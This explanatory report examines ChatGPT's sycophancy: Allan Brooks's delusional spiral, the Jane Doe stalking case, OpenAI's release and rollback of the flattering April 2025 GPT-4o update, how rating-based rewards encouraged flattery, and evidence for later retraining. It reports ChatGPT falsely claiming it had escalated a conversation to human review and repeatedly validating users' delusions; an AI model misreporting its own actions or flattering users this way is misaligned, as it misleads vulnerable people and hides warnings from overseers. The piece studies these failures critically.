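ChatGPT had made all this up. It cannot start a human review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems worked, but he told Nolan the chatbot was so adamant that he wondered whether the company had added the feature since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

The false assurances may also have kept some warnings from reaching OpenAI, because a user who believes he has filed a report has no reason to file another. Brooks, however, was sceptical enough to contact OpenAI's support team directly.

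He wrote that he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered full transcripts, and warned that others might be harmed before they could get away. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He wrote back that he was reporting serious psychological harm, and asked OpenAI to send the matter to its Trust and Safety team, which deals with abuse of the product, or to its lawyers. The next reply was a generic message about hallucination (a model's tendency to produce false statements) that encouraged him to give bad responses a thumbs-down.

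The advice was particularly unhelpful because a thumbs-down provides no way to report that a user has stopped eating and is writing to the National Security Agency.

Brooks's lawyers quote a better reply, in which a support agent wrote that his experience went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and highlighted "a critical failure in the safeguards". They say he received it when a person finally answered, but in Adler's account the personal reply was about names and memories. The acknowledgement most likely came later in the same correspondence. By then, at least one employee had understood the report, but neither account shows that the agent passed it on to anyone who could change the product.

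### What OpenAI's own classifiers found

Adler then ran classifiers on the transcript that OpenAI itself had built and released as part of its research with MIT, as Futurism reported. In one conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged these shares of its messages:

| Behaviour | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|
| Affirming that the user is unique | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
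| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

The conversation was about chronoarithmics and time travel. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, so these figures do not describe all three weeks. They also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. A cheerful chat about wedding plans might score highly for constant positivity too, so anyone who wanted to use these classifiers as a warning system would need to know how often they flag such chats. Adler did show that software OpenAI already owned could detect the chatbot's flattery of Brooks in message after message.

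He went further in his interview with Nolan, saying that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That is a reasonable inference, and he knows the company well, but he had left before Brooks's conversations. Futurism was more cautious, saying that OpenAI either wasn't using the classifiers or hadn't said that it was.

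OpenAI's statement to Nolan didn't address the classifiers. A spokesperson said that Brooks had talked with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler advising caution about such statements, since AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. The same caution applies a little to Adler, who is now a public critic of the industry. His figures are much easier to check than his view of OpenAI's internal workings, because the classifiers are public.

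### A warning about somebody else

In April 2026, a woman suing under the name Jane Doe alleged in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to act on a warning about her former boyfriend's delusions. The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had become convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. Doe alleges that GPT-4o told him that he was being watched, rated him "level 10 in sanity", and wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports on her supposed defects, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She has not seen his chat logs and relies on what he sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he blind-copied her.

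According to those emails, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it apologized and restored his access. He then wrote to the Trust and Safety team to demand his paid subscription back, and included a link to one of the reports on Doe. OpenAI replied that he should check that he had logged in to the right account. He answered that it was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them.

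The evidence from Doe's lawyers doesn't establish their claim that the employee who restored the account reviewed it when it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The title comes from a screenshot that the man sent on 25 September, almost four weeks after the reinstatement, and the lawyers also use the screenshot to argue that he got worse after he regained access.

The original flag may have been a mistake. His files included a theory that hundreds of millions of unborn babies were suffocating every night, which a classifier could conceivably take for a weapons discussion. A reviewer could have correctly decided that he wasn't building a weapon and still missed that he was very unwell. OpenAI had tied its weapons category to a ban, but nothing in the emails suggests that anyone assessed him for delusions.

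On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named the man, called him her stalker, and said that ChatGPT's authoritative-looking documents were validating his "severe, reality-distorting beliefs". She asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied from its support address the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was carefully reviewing it. Doe alleges that she never heard from the company again. The man's messages turned into threats, and police arrested him in January 2026. He faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

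In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that it was reviewing the filing and, "with current information", had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If it suspended them in April 2026, at least one was probably still active five months after her warning, which supports her. The company's silence alone doesn't prove that it did nothing, since it might have acted on the account and declined to discuss another user with her.

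### Who could see what, and when

The evidence for these signals ranges from text that outsiders have examined to executives' recollections and one side's claims in a lawsuit.

| Date | Signal | Who could see it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages | OpenAI's automatic systems | Allegation by his parents |
| March 2025 | Emails from enthralled users | Altman, other leaders and a few lieutenants | Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, with Kwon's recollection |
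| May 2025 | Constant validation of Brooks | Any OpenAI team that ran the classifiers; it is unknown whether one did | Documented in the transcript and Adler's analysis |
| After Brooks broke free | His reports of psychological harm | Support staff | Documented in emails that Adler and Brooks's lawyers quote |
| June 2025 | Colleagues' stories about relatives and friends | Heidecke | His recollection |
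| August 2025 | A delusional man's emails about his banned account | Trust and Safety staff | Emails quoted in Doe's complaint; their significance is alleged |
| November 2025 | Doe's warning | Support staff, and Trust and Safety if it read its inbox | Emails quoted in her complaint; the lack of action is alleged |

OpenAI's leaders could have read all of the March emails without learning about Adam Raine's flags, and the agent who answered Brooks had no obvious way of knowing that Altman had received similar stories two months earlier. Hill thinks the company did not realize how badly the chatbot was affecting people, according to an automated, error-prone summary of a December 2025 podcast, StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*. That is believable for the leadership in the spring of 2025. But OpenAI had published its own estimate of the scale by the time Doe wrote in November, so not knowing the scale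 can't explain how the company handled her warning.

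## Why did OpenAI release the April 2025 update when its own staff objected?

Before OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of its teams noticed that the model was too flattering. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because users who tried it in tests liked it and came back more often.

### How usage became a measure of success

ChatGPT began as a prototype that OpenAI expected to throw away, and when it became popular, Turley could not work out why people liked it. He spent his weeks doing 15-minute interviews with users, and each told him a different story. His first hire after the launch was a data scientist "because I was so confused", he told the journalist Alex Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*.

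OpenAI began tracking usage at hourly to monthly intervals in early 2023, and for this it hired an audience measurement company that it later bought. OpenAI's researchers were used to judging their work by how much a demonstration impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the researchers asked, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" He doesn't mention anyone warning that a chatbot designed to bring people back might learn to behave badly, although Krueger and others had raised a similar worry about Replika.

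By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure for OpenAI. Turley has defended it several times. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, he called retention "the thing we look at" and said that OpenAI didn't care at all how much time people spent in the product. He made a similar distinction in a July podcast from OpenAI (2025), arguing that someone who comes back three months later must have got something useful. ChatGPT made its money from subscriptions, so OpenAI had no advertisers to please with longer sessions.

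This argument is sensible for most users. But the April tests measured whether people came back each day, and OpenAI can't have followed anyone for three months, because it had released the previous version only in late March. A longer test also wouldn't have distinguished satisfied users from dependent ones.

Adjusting ChatGPT's personality was one way OpenAI could improve retention. Turley told Lenny's Podcast that roughly a third of the retention gains came from improving the model itself, including the Model Behavior team's work on how it talks. He said another third came from new abilities such as search and memory, and the rest from ordinary product work such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in.

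### From many candidates to HH

The April update was one of a series. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. For the April update, they built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training and tried to improve its science, its coding and traits that are harder to define, such as intuition. They were also improving its memory of past conversations.

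The first round of selection used prepared questions on subjects such as maths, coding and general chat. OpenAI also ran safety tests, which could block a release. These mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do something harmful, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

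OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so an update could score very well on intelligence and safety while flattering every user. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a rival company, had built an evaluation for it in 2022.

OpenAI then A/B tested a handful of versions with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither the employees nor OpenAI said how many people took part or how large HH's lead was.

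Model Behavior's designers then gave HH their usual hands-on test, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. They said HH "felt off", according to a member of the team. It tried too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language.

The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update. According to the company, some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

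Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack and then wrote something vaguer in its formal feedback. Each account may also be biased. The company's decision is easier to excuse if the warning was vague, and employees recalling an argument months later, after a public embarrassment, may remember their own side as clearer than it was. The difference matters because overruling a team that says "this model flatters people" is much worse than overruling one that says it doesn't like the tone. The Slack messages would settle what the team said. Neither account shows Model Behavior asking OpenAI to hold HH back, so "objected" may be slightly too strong.

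OpenAI then weighed the test results against its testers' objections and decided to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Turley was overseeing the update, but neither account names the person who made the final decision.

### The complaints and the rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that OpenAI had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025).

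Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". In another screenshot, it seemed to reassure someone who had chosen to save a toaster over three cows and two cats. A more worrying one appeared to show ChatGPT saying that it was "proud" of a user for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Screenshots are easy to fake or crop, but OpenAI itself later described the model as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

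By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the late-March version, which staff called GG. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The new instructions could only be a temporary fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the sycophancy is in its weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and the company can't just switch it off.

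That same Monday, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices to find out what had gone wrong. Turley recalled thinking that they needed to solve it "frickin' quickly".

Two months later, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on OpenAI's podcast that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and most people hadn't noticed it, but that the company had caught it early and taken it seriously.

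OpenAI did act fast, but Chen's description is rather alarming. If most users didn't notice that HH was flattering them, OpenAI can't rely on users to report flattery. The people who posted about the soggy cereal café were making fun of the chatbot and were in little danger from it.

### How ratings weakened the restraint on flattery

OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

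According to the second account, post-training has two main stages. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. Because these signals can conflict, the results depend heavily on how much weight OpenAI gives each one.

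For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user asks about a bad business idea. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6. The candid answer's lead on the main signal is unchanged, but it is no longer enough to win. Repeated over many thousands of prompts, results like this could teach a model to flatter.

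OpenAI believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, and fresher data and better use of memory may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but it is a known hazard that small changes can cause problems when combined in one model.

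This explanation is very plausible and fits what the war room found about exchanges users liked. But OpenAI made the diagnosis in a hurry and called it an "early assessment". The obvious check would be to train the same model again without the ratings and see whether the flattery goes away, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports doing this.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a long critique from May 2025, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher. He was surprised that the April update seemed to be the first time the company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. He thought that including it at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's first account describes the use of such ratings as if it were routine, so the update may only have been the first to use them in this way.

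### Should OpenAI have trusted its tests?

There was a reasonable case for releasing HH. The A/B tests involved only a small number of ChatGPT's users, but they recorded how those people used the model in their daily lives, while the objection was based on one team's impression. That team had spent years shaping ChatGPT's voice, so it was likely to notice, and perhaps dislike, any change to it. Users may have different taste from the designers. And if any team could stop an update because it felt wrong, without saying what was wrong, OpenAI would release very little.

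The company had also learned to distrust its insiders' impressions. On the night before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Chen recalled on OpenAI's podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The company released it anyway, and it became OpenAI's most successful product yet. Chen and Turley both concluded that people inside a laboratory are bad at predicting what the public will value. They also argued that frequent updates make each release less risky, because OpenAI can withdraw one that goes wrong.

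That argument works well for a clumsy feature but less well for a chatbot that congratulates people on stopping their medication. OpenAI can restore the old model in a day, but it can't undo what someone did on the chatbot's advice.

The 2022 precedent is also weaker than it looks. Sutskever worried that the model wasn't good enough, and usage can show whether people find a product useful. Model Behavior complained that HH was too eager to please. A model with that flaw would be expected to get higher ratings and more frequent visits, so those results couldn't show that the team was wrong.

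The test was also weak because OpenAI judged HH partly by thumbs-up ratings after training it partly on them. HH would therefore do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved.

Side-by-side comparisons may also have poorly predicted what even ordinary users would enjoy. A commenter quoted by Fortune suggested that users probably prefer the flattering answer when they compare two, but hate the flattery once it is everywhere.

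### What an A/B test can't see

Harm that is serious but rare is hard to detect, even with a well-run A/B test. In a hypothetical test, 100,000 people use the old version of a chatbot for a week and another 100,000 use the new one. In the old group, 50% of people return, compared with 51% in the new group. In the old group, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which matches OpenAI's later estimate for weekly users, and the new version raises this rate by a fifth.

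Two groups will never match exactly, even if they use identical chatbots. The standard error measures how far apart chance alone would typically put them. For two groups of *n* people with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference in the number of people is

√(*n* × *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *n* × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)).

For the return rate, this is √(25,000 + 24,990), or about 224 people. For crises it is very nearly √(70 + 84), or about 12.

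| Outcome (illustration) | Old version | New version | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who return | 50,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | 224 | 4.5 |
| People in crisis | 70 | 84 | 14 | 12.4 | 1.1 |

Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they take it seriously. The rise in the return rate is far above that threshold, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests. The rise in crises is well below the threshold. Two identical chatbots would differ by 14 or more crises in about a quarter of such tests, and a test of this size would fail to detect a real 20% increase in crises about 80% of the time.

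Someone reading the results would see a clear improvement in the return rate and a rise in crises too small to seem worth mentioning. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. Across that many people, the same rise would mean about 70,000 more people in crisis every week.

The main obstacle to detecting the rise in April 2025 was that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not have counted crises in an A/B test of any size. A short test would also have missed many of them, because a delusional spiral can take weeks to develop. If OpenAI had been counting crises, a test with about 600,000 people in each group would have had a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI had plenty of users for a test that size, though it would also have exposed more of them to the worse model.

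Flattery is much easier to measure than a crisis because it is much more common. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that one model flatters the user in 30% of its replies and another in 40%. A thousand replies from each would distinguish the two models about as clearly as the return rates in the table, and OpenAI could collect them without exposing any users to the new version. The lack of a sycophancy test was therefore a serious problem, because a test would have given Model Behavior a number to weigh against the return rate.

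OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call", and it was a bad decision even given what the company knew that week. OpenAI describes vibe checks as a way to catch problems that automatic tests and A/B tests might miss, so a good A/B result didn't justify dismissing a bad vibe check. Its staff already knew that sycophancy was a risk in GPT-4o, and anyone who knew the release process could have known that it didn't test for sycophancy. A week's delay would probably have done little harm, since the company expected the update to be so subtle that it made no proper announcement beyond Altman's post.

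### The new release rules

In its second account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block one.
- It would block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other tests and A/B experiments, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
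- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise deals directly with what happened to HH. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* accepts that this gives the expert testers a form of veto, and expresses amazement that OpenAI hadn't already treated such warnings as a possible reason to stop a launch. It would go further and bar the release of any model the testers distrust until someone has changed their minds. OpenAI's promise doesn't specify who decides whether a tester's unease is serious enough to stop a launch. If that person is also responsible for the return rate, the testers could easily be overruled again.

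In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings. The change should help with flattery that people tire of after a few days. It would do less for Allan Brooks, who was still enthralled two weeks into his delusion and would have said in a survey that ChatGPT had changed his life.

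A test for sycophancy would also miss other problems. Steven Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had not tested for sycophancy, and hoped it would now build a test for every goal in the Model Spec. That is a good idea, but it would take a lot of work. By August 2025, Turley was saying on Lenny's Podcast that the company measured sycophancy with every release.

### Why going back to GG did not end the problem

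OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" behaviour. But on the Sunday before the rollback, Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. One of those updates was GG, the version OpenAI then restored.

An exchange on 25 April also hints that the trouble began before HH. A user complained that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). HH had finished rolling out only that day, so "lately" probably referred to the past few weeks, when the default was GG.

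OpenAI could have gone back to a version before GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Each update combined new abilities and a new personality in a single model, so the company couldn't keep those gains without the flattery. A more cautious company might have accepted a less capable chatbot for a few weeks while it built the missing test. But that would have made ChatGPT worse at homework and programming for hundreds of millions of people, and in April OpenAI knew much less about the delusional spirals than it did by the summer.

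OpenAI also had little evidence of how sycophantic GG was, because its release process still had no test for sycophancy. "More balanced" meant more balanced than HH, which was not very balanced itself.

OpenAI's technical explanation doesn't cover GG's flattery either. If the company introduced the new ratings signal in the April update, the signal can't have caused flattery in a model from March. Something else in GG's training must have caused it, perhaps older kinds of human feedback, and removing the new signal would have left that cause in place. The post-mortem does explain well why HH was worse than GG.

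HH was the default for less than a week, and few of the best-known cases fall within that period. Adam Raine began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, the same month that the delighted emails that puzzled Altman arrived. Eugene Torres asked about simulation theory and Allan Brooks asked about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the widely mocked version.

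## How did OpenAI retrain its models, and how strong is the evidence that it worked?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Later that month, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, the company admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT correctly points a user who mentions suicide to a hotline, but many messages later gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

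Safeguards that held up only in short exchanges gave the least protection to heavy users such as Allan Brooks.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

"Degrade" is a slightly misleading word, because a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. A new chat uses the same model as before, apart from anything the memory feature carries over. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation. At message 3 it has little to go on except its training and OpenAI's instructions, but at message 300 it also has 299 earlier messages that set a pattern. If its earlier replies agreed that the user had discovered a new branch of mathematics, another reply like that is a natural continuation.

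OpenAI's post didn't explain the weakness. It probably arose partly because long examples were scarce in training. A person can rate a reply to a single message in a minute or two, but would need days to read a conversation like Brooks's.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how the length of a conversation affects a model's replies. They took chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, gave a model part of a conversation ending with a user's message, and had it write the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the reply failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. The failure rate rose to 41.1% when the model was also given the 350 messages that came before.

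The extra messages may do this partly by giving the model more bad replies to copy, which would fit the self-reinforcing pattern that Mehta and colleagues found. But even after Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown a behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which the model discouraged harm by about 4 points. Sycophancy didn't change measurably. A company therefore can't fix the problem just by improving the first few replies, though that should help.

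### GPT-5 and the October update

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI claimed in August that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

The company also described a case that ChatGPT might still get wrong. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says enthusiastically that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play, or reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI's earlier safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm, but neither this user nor Brooks was talking about hurting himself.

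On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to better handle conversations with users in crisis, and on 27 October it published an account of the work, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff first mapped the kinds of harm that could occur, then measured them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then retrained the model, changed the product and measured the harms again.

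Most of this depends on detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each describes one kind of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses to it. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion. The emotional reliance taxonomy is meant to distinguish healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

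OpenAI can use a taxonomy to score a reply by whether it was good for the user, even if the user would give it a thumbs-down. It had no way to do this in April. How well the score works in training depends on how much weight OpenAI gives it, which the company hasn't disclosed.

The company drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to this work. Some wrote ideal responses, the kind of material a model imitates in the first stage of post-training. Others rated or analysed responses from different models, or advised on the general approach.

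OpenAI also changed the Model Spec, which already had rules on suicide. The new text made four goals more explicit:

- The model should support and respect users' relationships with other people.
- It should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with mental or emotional distress.
- It should respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania.
- It should pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide or self-harm.

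The first of these is a change of direction. A leaked strategy paper from January 2025 had described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI published sample replies from the retrained model. In one, the model answers a terrified user who believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. It tells him that it takes his fear seriously, then says plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It suggests a breathing exercise and asks whether he would talk to a friend, a relative or a doctor.

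This is far better than what ChatGPT told Eugene Torres. But the case is fairly easy because the user is frightened, describes a classic symptom of psychosis and begs for help. Torres and Brooks came with an interesting idea and, at least at first, were enjoying the conversation.

### How many users show signs of crisis

The October post gave OpenAI's first public estimates of how common these conversations are. The table converts them at 800 million weekly users.

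| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people fall into more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The total would be 1.2 million people if the groups overlapped completely and nearly 3 million if they didn't overlap at all.

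These estimates don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of the 560,000 would have been unwell anyway. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's, but any resemblance is probably a coincidence because the two measure different things. Theirs is the share of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened through chatbot use at some point in more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all its users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause.

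OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when an event is rare. A worked example shows why. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, and that a classifier is 99% accurate, meaning that it gives the right answer for 99% of the true cases and for 99% of everything else. A million messages would produce these results:

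| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 99 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are correct, which is less than 1%, because the harmless messages are so much more numerous.

Anyone who simply counted the flags would put the rate at about 1%, a hundred times too high. It is possible to correct for this if the error rates are known:

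true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (1.0098% − 1%) ÷ (99% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is right. But if the analysts thought the false alarm rate was 0.99% when it was really 1%, an error of one hundredth of a percentage point, the formula would give 0.02%, double the correct figure.

OpenAI published no error rates with its figures and didn't explain how it had corrected for false alarms, so the 560,000 is best treated as a rough estimate. The true number could easily be twice that, or half, which would still be 280,000 people a week.

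### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence that the retraining had worked. In the table, a failure is a response that doesn't fully comply with the taxonomy.

| Evidence | Comparison | Psychosis, mania and delusions | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | After the October update, against GPT-5 of 15 August | 65% fewer failures | 65% fewer failures | About 80% fewer failures |
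| Clinicians' ratings of hard cases | October GPT-5 against GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired responses (677 rated) | 52% fewer (630 rated) | 42% fewer (507 rated) |
| Automated tests on hard cases | October GPT-5 against GPT-5 of 15 August | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% | From 77% to 91% | From 50% to 97% |

The automated tests show the largest gains but are the weakest evidence. OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, trained the model to follow them, and then used language models to grade how well it followed them. A model trained this way should score well whether or not the taxonomies describe the right response.

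The choice of test cases also exaggerates the gain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around situations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This selection partly explains why the August model scored only 27%, and it made improvement by a later model almost certain.

*DelusionEval* happens to show how large this effect can be. Moore and colleagues selected stretches of conversation in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and 86.2% of the original replies were delusional on their measure. When they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, which had probably written most of those replies, the rate was only 50.3%. Nobody had retrained anything. (The original chats may also have included memories or hidden instructions that the replay lacked.)

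The clinicians' ratings deserve more trust, because trained people judged the answers. They also show a much smaller improvement. If GPT-5 failed 25% less often than GPT-4o in August, and the October update removed 65% of the remaining failures, the new model should have failed about 74% less often than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found a drop of 39% for mental health conversations. Real traffic contains easier cases than the clinicians saw, so the figures needn't match, but a gap this large is a reason to prefer the smaller one.

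The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This is moderate agreement at best, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Random disagreement usually makes two models look more alike than they are, so the real difference may be somewhat larger than 39% to 52%. Bias would be a bigger worry, and OpenAI didn't state whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

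OpenAI also reported all the clinicians' results in relative terms and didn't publish the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired responses fell from 50% of hard cases to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%.

The figures from real conversations come closest to what users experienced. They include the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time, such as switching sensitive chats to a different model. But OpenAI can count failures only in conversations that its classifiers recognize as sensitive, so it may miss failures in conversations that stay cheerful as the user becomes more delusional.

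To test long conversations, OpenAI built a new set of difficult examples from real-world scenarios and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It illustrated this with conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. That is an important test, but it provides little evidence of how the model behaves after working with a user on a false discovery for three weeks.

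It is also unclear whether 95% refers to conversations or to single replies. If it refers to replies, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 replies is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so few users would face that risk, but those who did would be the ones in the worst trouble.

### What outside testers found

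Outsiders broadly agree that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o. Dr Nina Vasan, director of Brainstorm, a Stanford psychiatry lab, worked with the advocacy group Common Sense Media to compare the two models in October 2025. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, whereas GPT-4o generically suggested calling a crisis line. She called some of GPT-5's responses "truly beautifully done" but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" in long conversations.

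In November, the two groups published a broader assessment, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). They tested ChatGPT and three rivals on 13 conditions that affect teenagers, using teen accounts with parental controls for ChatGPT. Psychiatrists based the scenarios on their experience with patients. The testers sent single messages that stated a problem clearly, and also held longer conversations in which symptoms appeared gradually.

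The chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm much better than before, and often gave appropriate answers in short exchanges. In longer conversations their performance "degraded dramatically". They missed hints that a clinician would have put together, offered medical explanations for psychiatric symptoms, and lost track of the main concern. Common Sense Media rated the risk as unacceptable and advised teenagers not to use any of the four for emotional support. That conclusion covers all four products together, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT alone. But Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, later said that ChatGPT specifically had made "meaningful progress" and still "becomes less safe during extended conversations".

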